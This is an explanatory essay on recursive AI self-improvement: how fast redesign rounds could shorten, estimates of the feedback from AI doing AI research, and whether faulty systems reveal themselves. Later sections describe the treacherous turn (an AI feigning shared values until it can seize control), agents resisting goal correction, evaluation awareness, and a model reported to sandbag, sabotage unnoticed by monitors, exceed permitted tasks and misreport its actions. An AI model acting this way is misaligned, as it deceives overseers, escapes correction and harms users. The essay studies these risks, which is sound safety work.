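Some of this work has reached the prototype stage. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a machine that starts from a small seed and gets better at handling unfamiliar situations by modelling itself and its surroundings as it gains experience. In slides with the same title, Steunebrink (2017) says that a system's changes to itself should be small and provisional, and should add to what is already there. The system should rate each change over time and be able to undo it.

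But Steunebrink concludes that under these rules, a system doesn't need to reason about its changes or prove anything about them, because experience will show which ones to keep. This is close to what the Darwin Gödel Machine does. It also means that even supporters of a long education think a system can make its first change without an accurate self-model, though it needs one to become good at choosing changes.

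How much self-understanding matters depends on how long it takes to test a change. Suppose a system understands itself so badly that only one change in a hundred helps. If each test takes an hour, it will find a useful change after about four days on average. If each test requires a 90-day training run, and the system can do only one at a time, it will take about 25 years. If the system understood itself well enough that half its changes helped, it would need only about six months. Systems can run tests in parallel or try changes on small models first, but parallel training runs are expensive, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

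The other danger is that a system makes itself worse. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their system that kept only the latest working agent, so each change built on the one before, good or bad. Its score on SWE-bench rose only from 20% to 23%. Keeping an archive of earlier versions prevents this, but only if the tests reveal the damage. If a change made an agent better at coding but also slightly more willing to deceive people, a coding test would favour the change, and the agent's descendants could inherit both effects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-improvement could make such faults worse over successive generations.

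A system therefore doesn't need to understand itself to make changes that are quick to test and easy to undo, which include most changes to its tools and many changes to its code. Self-understanding is more plausibly necessary for changes that require a new training run or whose effects appear only much later. Developers who expect a system's ignorance of itself to prevent all self-modification will be wrong first about the changes that are easiest to test and undo.

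Steunebrink says that teachers must make sure an AI's ethical values are stable before what he calls the "deadline of control", the point at which the AI can stop someone from pressing its off switch, physically or by persuasion. In his view, people have to make good use of the learning period, because the AI's ignorance won't protect them once that period ends.

### Improvement without a self

The premise also assumes that the system doing the redesigning is the one being redesigned. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that this is the wrong way to picture AI progress. People develop AI systems through many separate research and development tasks, such as suggesting designs, writing code and running tests. Drexler expects AI technology to improve faster and faster as AI systems take over more of these tasks, without any single agent having to rewrite itself.

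If Drexler is right, a system doesn't need an accurate model of itself to redesign itself. An AI system that designs computer chips needs to understand chips, and one that suggests better training methods needs to understand training. Similarly, a biologist can discover how to improve people's memory without knowing much about how her own memory works. AlphaEvolve, for example, found faster code for training Gemini models because people gave it a piece of code and a way to score it. It didn't have to know that it would itself run on such models.

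Drexler thinks agents that transform themselves will become easier to build but less useful, because by then a collection of AI services will already provide very advanced abilities. He also argues that people can guide and monitor this kind of research without slowing it down much, since they don't have to take part in every step.

Developers can inspect what passes from one service to the next instead of relying on a system's ignorance for protection, as in *Safe Baby AGI*. But they have no single new system to watch, and the whole process may produce more capable systems faster than anyone can check them, even if each service is narrow and well behaved. Drexler's picture would also stop being accurate if developers handed the whole process to a single agent because that was cheaper or more convenient than coordinating hundreds of services.

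### Would a system want to change itself?

A system that can redesign itself might still choose not to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent that can make any change to itself would choose to change its goals. Its example is an agent that plays chess by sending moves as text. The agent gets rewards for winning, but discovers a bug that lets it reset its goals by sending a command, so that every situation counts as a complete success.

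Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 out of 1 at each step. A reward one step later is worth 0.9 times as much to it, so its whole future is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the command:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have at the time. After the reset, every step will count as 1, so the future will be worth 10. It sends the command.
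- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goals, but doesn't take into account that the command will change how it plays. It expects 6 either way, so it is indifferent and might send the command by accident.
- A *realistic* agent also judges the future by its present goals, but it predicts that after the reset it will stop trying to win. If it would then get only 0.1 per step, the future is worth 1, and it doesn't send the command.

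Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent will change itself only in ways that leave it just as good at achieving its original goals. This is reassuring only if those goals are good. The agent would resist developers who tried to correct a mistake in its goals, and it might switch off its own ability to learn new goals.

The proof assumes that the agent correctly predicts what each change will do. A real system with a poor self-model could try to preserve its goals and still alter them by mistake. Self-knowledge therefore helps a system keep its goals, but a system can change itself without it. This is dangerous for developers, because a system they have tested and found safe could accidentally give itself different goals.

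Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a capable AI would see this danger and hold back, because the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI apply equally to an AI considering building one. If an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, the new AI may take apart the first one's computers. Giving the new AI a copy of the same goal doesn't solve the problem. If each is rewarded only for the paper clips it makes itself, they will compete for the same metal, and the more capable one will probably win.

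On this view, the outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk of doing so, and to make sure that an improved version shares its goals. Salib expects most AIs to recognise the risk before they can remove it. He predicts that if AIs get to decide, progress will level off for a time at around human ability. He also argues that AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can.

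Salib's argument is more convincing for large changes than for small ones. An agent that gives itself a better tool for editing files isn't creating a rival, so it has little reason to worry. But many small changes could add up to a large one, and the agent might not notice when its goals began to shift.

His argument also gives developers little protection from the systems that most need watching, because an AI will go ahead if it fails to see the danger or wrongly believes it has solved the problem. Developers can use an AI to build a more capable successor whether or not the AI wants one, by giving it one piece of the work at a time, as Google DeepMind did when it asked AlphaEvolve for faster code.

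## How long would each round of self-redesign take?

A system that improves itself by trial and error needs time to run its trials, and developers can use that time to examine one version before the next arrives. They would have three months if each round took that long, but at four hours, the average for the Darwin Gödel Machine, they would struggle even to read through the changes.

That system was quick because it did not change its language model. A round that changes the model has more steps. A researcher or an AI system has an idea, turns it into code, tries the code in small experiments, uses it in a large training run, and tests the resulting model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats the developers, their computers and their AI models as one system, so a round can get faster even while people still do part of the work.

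Faster thinking shortens some of these steps much more than others. Suppose a round takes 100 days, with 20 for ideas and code, 30 for small experiments, 40 for the training run and 10 for tests. If an AI system thinks and writes code 100 times as fast as people, the 20 days shrink to about five hours, but the round still takes about 80 days. A better researcher can save more time by choosing experiments that are more likely to work. To shorten the round further, the developer needs more chips, or software that uses its existing chips more efficiently.

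Experiments use far more computing power than the training runs that produce finished models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. Even an AI system that has many good ideas a day may therefore have to wait for the computing power to test them.

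Getting more chips takes even longer, because making them takes months and building a new factory takes years. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish between AI that improves AI software, AI that designs better chips and AI that helps manufacture more of them. Software can improve without new chips or factories, so most estimates of how quickly AI could redesign itself assume a fixed supply of chips.

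### Rounds that get shorter

If the first round takes 100 days and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before, all the rounds together take

$$100 + 100r + 100r^2 + \dots = \frac{100}{1-r} \text{ days}$$

The total is 200 days at $r = 0.5$ and 1,000 days at $r = 0.9$. If $r$ is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

No real system could get through endless rounds, because each one must take some minimum time. But developers can also use the sum to work out when the rounds will become too short for them to respond. In the invented example at the start, the developers needed 18 days to halt their system. At $r = 0.5$, the fourth round takes only 12.5 days, so after 175 days the system starts to change faster than they can respond. At $r = 0.9$, this happens after 833 days, in the eighteenth round.

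An $r$ of 1 can still mean very rapid progress. If each round takes 100 days and doubles the software's efficiency, the software will be about 1,000 times as efficient after ten rounds, or less than three years.

Each round produces a better AI researcher, which lowers $r$ by shortening the next round. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which raises $r$ by making the next round longer. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past rates of progress that the first effect could be the stronger one once AI has taken over AI research, which would put $r$ below 1.

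### Training each model from scratch

Large training runs take about three months, which seems to limit how quickly AI systems could redesign themselves. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson assumed that AI systems already do all AI research and asked how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. His rough estimate, ignoring retraining, is five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

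To double the pace of the whole cycle, a developer must also halve the training time. Developers normally use more efficient software to train a more capable model in the same time, but they could instead train an equally capable model in half the time, if they can still divide the work among their chips. This uses up one more doubling of software efficiency, so the pace of progress doubles after six doublings instead of five.

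If a round means one doubling of efficiency, $r$ is $2^{-1/5}$, or about 0.87, without retraining and $2^{-1/6}$, or about 0.89, with it. If the first round takes 100 days, retraining raises the total from about 770 days to 920, in line with Davidson's figure of roughly 20%. Retraining adds proportionally more time if progress would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of efficiency doubled the pace, retraining would raise $r$ from 0.5 to 0.71 and the total from 200 days to about 340.

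Davidson also built a simple simulation in which the automation of AI research comes as a surprise, when training runs still take 100 days. Software progress starts at about ten times its 2025 pace, and half the computing power goes to retraining. The table gives the months until the model's equations reach infinity, which stands for whatever limit a real system would run into.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 100 days | First training run of 30 days |
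|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With a 100-day run, retraining makes the process take more than three times as long. The delay is much bigger than 20% because developers who don't expect the acceleration have no reason to shorten their training runs beforehand. If automation arrives gradually, they will have shortened them already, so retraining will slow the process less.

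Retraining therefore slows self-redesign but doesn't stop it. Forethought published this analysis as a rough research note. The simulation leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools, better instructions and more efficient ways of running a finished model. Davidson thinks these could make a very fast takeoff possible even if training remains slow.

### How far software could go

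A short burst of progress might end before it made much difference. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated both the speed and the size of such an explosion by running a simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. They found about a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including progress from new chips.

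The size depends on how efficient software can become before it reaches its limits. To estimate this, the researchers asked people how much more efficient than the human brain it could get. In a discussion of the results, one author agreed that these guesses were much more uncertain than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

### What the feedback is worth now

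These estimates describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to keep speeding up with no extra people or chips. If a round means a fixed percentage gain in efficiency, this is the same as asking whether $r$ is below 1.

They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. On this scale, a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, 0.065 points make it about 1% more productive. Over recent years, research effort and software efficiency have each roughly tripled annually, which suggests that 1% more effort eventually buys about 1% more efficiency. The original 1% gain has then reproduced itself. The feedback can therefore sustain an acceleration only if each point adds more than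 15%:

$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{0.15}_{\text{research gain per point}} \times \underbrace{6.5}_{\text{points from efficiency}} \approx 1$$

To estimate the actual gain per point, they start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, since $1.09^{16} \approx 4$. Each 1% gain in efficiency then leads to a further gain of a little under 0.6%, which leads to another of about 0.3%, so the effect fades.

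On these figures, $r$ is above 1, and the rounds would get longer if developers stopped adding people and chips. Developers keep adding both, so AI can improve very quickly without the feedback being self-sustaining.

This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and another survey they cite found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But they also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though a twofold gain would not.

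Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Their METR note on it, *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), calls the numerical estimates a very loose first draft. They see several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

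Self-improvement could fizzle out if AI improves only part of the work. If training has two equally expensive parts and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Some parts can also improve only so far. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause growth spurts, each lasting until some part that AI can't yet improve limits overall progress.

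A shortage of computing power could also delay a round of self-redesign. Some improvements to training help mainly in very large models, so a developer with a fixed supply of chips may discover better methods but be unable to use them. If AI labour and experiments also have to grow together, extra AI researchers will mostly be left waiting to run experiments.

### The length of a development cycle

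Burtsev reaches a similar threshold using a different method. He divides how much an improvement raises later research productivity by how much harder the next improvement has become. If this ratio, $R$, is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next.

Even then, the effects can't grow more than $R$-fold in a cycle, however much the developer spends on research. With $R = 1.2$ and cycles of 90 days, they take at least 342 days to double. With cycles of 30 days, they could double in 114 days. A developer who wants to know how quickly it might lose control of its systems should therefore track the length of its cycles as well as the size of its gains.

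Fast progress alone is not evidence of a self-amplifying process, because more money and chips can produce it even when $R$ is below 1. A process with $R$ just above 1 may also look ordinary at first. Developers could therefore cross the threshold without noticing, and they would not be able to tell from a chart of test scores.

A single company can also be unable to tell that the threshold has been crossed. Suppose an improvement worth 1 unit at one developer leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 units at its only rival, which learns from published papers and departing staff. If the rival's improvements have the same effects, neither company's progress would sustain itself alone, but together the two would produce 1.1 units from every 1. Each company could correctly report that its own feedback was too weak for an acceleration even as the industry accelerated.

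Burtsev expects amplification within any one approach to AI to end eventually. In his model, improvements become harder as a system nears the limit of what the approach can do. If $R$ starts at 1.5 and the feedback stays equally strong, $R$ drops below 1 once the system is more than a third of the way to that limit. A new approach would move the limit and could restart amplification.

### A learning algorithm that needs few chips

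All these calculations assume that AI research will keep needing a lot of computing power. Byrnes (2025) disagrees in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks that language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human writing, and that this will keep them well short of the most powerful AI. He expects a different learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, to replace them.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The same basic design allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets, though they didn't evolve to build rockets. The design can't be extremely complicated, because the instructions for building it fit in the human genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. He guesses that an AI using such an algorithm would need roughly one gaming graphics card to run at human speed, and that training it from scratch would take no more hardware.

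If Byrnes is right, a shortage of chips would hardly slow self-redesign. A company with 100,000 suitable chips could train 100,000 different versions at once instead of waiting months for one. There would also be much less work between versions. To make a language model run a restaurant, developers might collect documents from restaurants and build a simulated restaurant for it to practice in. Byrnes thinks his kind of AI would simply learn the job as a person does, but much faster.

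The brain proves that such an algorithm is possible, but that doesn't mean anyone is about to find it. Neuroscientists have looked for decades, and short instructions can produce a very complicated result. A human brain also needs about 20 years of experience to mature. An AI that went through the same experience 100 times as fast would need 73 days, but only if it could get that experience from recordings and simulations.

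Byrnes's AI would resemble the baby in *Safe Baby AGI* more closely than any language model does, since it would start out ignorant and learn by exploring. Developers could watch it during this early learning period. But learning that needs only one graphics card could take place on a computer that nobody is monitoring.

### Does intelligence have to wait for experience?

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that faster redesign would not help much, because intelligence depends on a body, a culture and a lifetime of experience as well as a brain. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". Chollet suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and pointed out that children who grow up without human company don't develop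 normal human abilities. If he is right, a better-designed system must still spend time learning from experience, and later rounds won't get much shorter.

Chollet also appealed to a theorem stating that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), using the example of a coin that may be biased. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, an old rule due to Laplace gives

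$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule's estimate of the chance of heads is about two thirds. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, whereas a fixed estimate of 73% is right for only one bias. The learning rule would be useless in a world where the past was no guide to the future, and the theorem includes all such worlds. The real world is full of patterns, and in it some methods are more general than others.

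Yudkowsky answers the point about experience with the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The original version learned from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play without using those games. Within three days it played far better than any person, even though human players had built up their knowledge over many centuries.

Go, like chess, is an easy case because a computer can simulate the rules perfectly and play games very quickly. Chollet's objection is much stronger for running a company or treating patients, where experience comes only as fast as events happen in the real world. It is weaker for AI research, because much of the experience a researcher needs comes from running code. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this difference by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter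 to the rest of the economy. Self-redesign could speed up progress in the narrow abilities long before the broad ones, so a system might finish each round faster than the last while remaining inexperienced at most jobs.

### How much AI research AI does

To measure $r$ directly, someone would have to time a series of equally large improvements made with the same people and chips. Nobody has published such measurements for a leading developer. The available evidence covers only parts of a round, and most of it comes from companies reporting on their own products.

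Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is strong evidence that AI can do the coding part of a round quickly. It is much weaker evidence about the other parts, because the task has a clear goal, a small model and a result that a computer can check within minutes.

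METR studied a harder version of the problem, a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times as fast, or about 4.4% per improvement. METR estimated that each 1% speedup took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed, though it stressed that the figure is very uncertain. AI agents had contributed little to this progress. Improvements are evidently much harder to find in a program that has already had dozens of them than they were in Anthropic's exercise.

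AI is also starting to help choose what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude's research decisions were better than people's 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. A better choice saves an entire experiment, so this could shorten a round more than faster coding does.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the models' errors could affect the result.

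OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help along the way. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

A chart from OpenAI's report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise at the end began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers clearly find the agents useful, but spending doesn't measure research progress.

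METR's *task horizons* are the best-known figures from outside the companies. A model's horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In METR's figures, it rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, and to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

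METR calculated in January 2026 that horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. An $r$ below 1 would produce shorter doubling times. But developers also bought far more chips and hired more people during those years, and nobody has worked out how much of the change came from AI doing research. METR also measures horizons mostly on software tasks with clear goals, so a model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do every task that takes a researcher two days.

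Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, even though its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024. The index helps explain the difference. If Claude leads 26% of the work, and that part took no time while the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

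## Would a faulty system show itself while it is still learning?

A pause between versions of a system helps developers only if they can see what is wrong with the current version. Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagree about whether they could. Bostrom worries that a dangerous AI would look better and better until it was too strong to stop. Goertzel expects it to show its faults early, while it is still too clumsy to hide them.

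### The treacherous turn

Bostrom calls his scenario the treacherous turn. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, divide it into three stages:

1. At a low level of intelligence, the AI can do only simple tasks, and it does them as people want. Its values differ from theirs, but the difference doesn't matter yet.
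2. At an intermediate level, it realises that its values differ, and that people would reprogram it or switch it off if it acted on them. It also discovers that it can pretend to share their values until it is more intelligent.
3. At a high level, it takes control of the world, so that nobody can reprogram it or switch it off, and pursues its own values.

Similarly, a dishonest bookkeeper might keep perfect accounts for as long as the firm audits new staff.

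The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* attributes the change in an AI's behavior to its growing power. A weak AI does best by trading and cooperating with people, and by looking friendly so that they have less reason to shut it down. Once it can take what it wants and resist a shutdown, it no longer needs to cooperate or look friendly. Before then, an AI with good values and a patient AI with bad ones would both behave well, so observing good behavior doesn't make either one more likely.

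Bostrom also describes a turn that involves no pretence beforehand. In his example, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers and earning money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Before then, developers who could read its every thought would have found no plot. They could have found the fault only by working out what the goal would lead a much more capable system to do.

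### The sordid stumble

Goertzel replies that to fake good values, an AI must learn which of its behaviours people object to, and then learn to imitate the ones they like. In this intermediate stage, before it has learned both, it will misbehave in plain view of people who are smarter than it is. Baum and colleagues named this scenario the sordid stumble.

*Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (Goertzel, 2016) goes further, arguing that an AI will probably adopt human values sincerely if it learns them through experience as its intelligence grows towards the human level. In a version of the argument on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, Goertzel says that for a system with limited resources, having human values is much easier than faking them. A system that fakes them needs its own goals as well as a detailed model of everyone else's, and "maintaining a web of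 lies rapidly gets very complicated". He adds that people who live in a foreign culture very often end up adopting it instead of pretending to.

His claim applies only if the teaching is consistent and thorough and the system has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask. He also accepts that the claim may be truer of some designs than of others. The leading systems of 2026 seem unlikely to meet the condition about computing power, because a model that can do several days' worth of research has plenty of capacity to spare when someone asks it to summarise an email.

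Consistent teaching is also difficult, because teachers may sometimes reward an answer that only looks right. According to the Alignment Forum, many tasks reward a system for becoming more capable, but relatively few reward it for having exactly the same goals as a human.

Goertzel also draws on an argument by Richard Loosemore, another critic of Bostrom. In Loosemore's example, an AI told to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip, though it knows that its developers didn't mean this. Loosemore asks why such an AI had not behaved like this all along. Told to put a red block on a green one, it might have written a sonnet, and its developers would have scrapped it long before it was dangerous. This argument is convincing for an AI that generally ignores what people mean, but less so for one that does what people mean until it has something to gain by not doing so, because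 it would gain nothing by disobeying an instruction to stack blocks.

In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think one especially likely. He suggests studying the question in AIs below human level, for example by testing whether the relationship between an AI and its creator affects the chance of a turn. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* lists two early efforts of this kind, Stuart Armstrong's toy model from 2016 and Michaël Trazzi's simple simulated world from 2018.

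Such experiments can show how a turn might come about, but it's hard to extrapolate from them. Bostrom thinks that more intelligence makes an AI safer up to some point and more dangerous beyond it. If so, researchers who extended a trend from weak systems would wrongly expect much more intelligent ones to be safer. They might learn more by pairing a weak system with an even weaker supervisor, since a turn depends on which of the two is stronger.

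### How long the clumsy stage lasts

Trazzi has argued that Bostrom and Goertzel disagree mainly about how long an AI takes to learn to deceive its supervisor, and how obvious its bad values are in the meantime. Before it can deceive on purpose, the AI has to learn that it has a supervisor, and then realise that it would prefer the supervisor not to watch. If these steps take months and the AI does alarming things throughout, Goertzel is right. If they take an afternoon, or the AI's behaviour looks like an ordinary bug, developers will probably miss these steps.

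Trazzi compared the AI with a child, whose parents can correct its behaviour while its lies are still unconvincing. In a survey of the parents of more than 750 young children, described in Nautilus' *Babies learn the art of deception before their first birthday*, about a quarter of the children had tried to deceive someone before they were 10 months old, and half had by 17 months. Parents therefore have years in which to notice and respond.

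Developers may not have that long. If the clumsy stage lasts one day and they test the system once a week, there is a one in seven chance that a test falls within it. Daily tests would catch that stage, but they would help only if they brought out the fault. A system that is still learning also makes many honest mistakes, and developers may take its first clumsy lie for another one.

The clumsy stage might not happen. Before it has done anything wrong, an AI could work out by reasoning alone that it has a supervisor and would be better off without one. An AI with a harmful goal might also see no practical way to pursue that goal until it was far more capable than people, and so behave well until then without pretending.

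### Six probabilities

Baum and colleagues put the disagreement into numbers with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how separate failures combine to cause a disaster. In their model, a catastrophe requires six things:

- Superintelligent AI is possible.
- Someone creates a seed AI, and it improves itself.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains enough power to dominate the world.
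- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It fails to give itself safe goals.
- Nothing else, such as another AI, deters it.

The probability of catastrophe is the product of the six:

$$P = P_1 \times P_2 \times P_3 \times P_4 \times P_5 \times P_6$$

For convenience, Baum and colleagues set the first, second and last to 1. They gave each of the others two values, one for Bostrom's position and one for Goertzel's, and then decided how much weight to give each view.

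| | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The dispute about the treacherous turn affects the first row, because an AI is easier to contain if it reveals its values early. The second row reflects how hard each man thinks it is to teach an AI human values. In the third row, Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, while Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on the same values.

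Bostrom's values give a risk of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 51%, and Goertzel's give 10%. With the weights in the table, the risk is about 25%. Baum and colleagues stress that their values are illustrative. They made the estimates with little effort and say that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also think that 25% is probably too high, since it isn't certain that anyone will create a seed AI.

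In this model, the treacherous turn accounts for little of the difference between Bostrom's and Goertzel's risk estimates. Switching only Bostrom's containment value to Goertzel's lowers the risk from 51% to 43%. Baum and colleagues deliberately kept this gap small because containment also depends on how fast takeoff is and how well people can restrain an AI that is already powerful. Even with Goertzel's value, containment fails half the time, so an AI could give itself away and still escape. Whether deception succeeds depends on how thoroughly people check as well as on how well the AI lies.

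Baum and colleagues put a weight of 0.9 on the stumble partly because the AI systems of 2017 could recognise faces but were far from able to outwit people with elaborate lies. They also expected an AI to misbehave well before it could deceive people, which would leave plenty of time to respond. The first reason is out of date, since AI systems can now write fluent and convincing falsehoods.

In the model, confining a young AI, as *Safe Baby AGI* recommends, also has a drawback. Isolating it from people makes containment less likely to fail, but may also keep it from learning what people value. Bostrom favours strict isolation, while Goertzel thinks an AI is safer with plenty of human contact. Baum and colleagues suggest that developers could give the confined AI a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection. Pretraining on human text does something similar, though that text also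 includes much about how people deceive one another.

### Faults that came to light

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking.

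This is good evidence that developers can find a serious fault before release and act on it. But the fault appeared in a model that was already capable. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop halfway, but worse at staying within the limits users set. Goertzel expected clumsy misbehaviour to come early, before an AI had learned what people object to, whereas this model was more capable than the one before it and behaved worse. Testers also caught its false accounts because they knew what it had actually done, and developers won't always have such a record to check against.

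AI systems can misbehave openly without anyone noticing at the time. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions more than 50 cases in which OpenAI's agents posted images from ChatGPT users to photo-sharing websites. OpenAI is still reviewing what its newer models did during testing and has said it may find more incidents.

Engadget also reports that OpenAI will look for the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. It will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. The plan may well work, but if the grader cannot tell an honest report from a convincing false one, the training will reward both. A later model that passes the tests might be honest, or it might have learned to avoid only the falsehoods that testers catch.

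### Tests that a model recognises

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that models were less likely to misbehave covertly when they thought they were being tested.

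Test results become less informative as more models recognise the tests, even if none of the models has bad intentions. A model may recognise a test without cheating on it, but its result is then weaker evidence of how it behaves when it isn't being tested. Similarly, police learn little about how people usually drive by counting the speeders who pass a marked car.

A model can become about ten times as likely to recognise a test within one training run. The figures come from a single run, so other models may learn this faster or more slowly. Developers who test only the finished model would miss the earlier period when it was least likely to recognise a test.

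### Reasoning that is harder to follow

Developers can also look for faults by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that this works less well for GPT-6 Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed too. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

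Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Astra was more likely than its predecessors to change how it wrote its reasoning when it had information that someone was grading it. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Astra also writes down its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says was unintentional.

Some researchers are more worried about future systems. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model repeat some of its internal calculations before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the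 effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

OpenAI's findings are mostly about what Astra can do when someone tells it to evade its monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra behaves better, but the number of flags depends on two things:

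$$\text{flags} = \text{misbehaviours} \times \text{share that the monitor catches}$$

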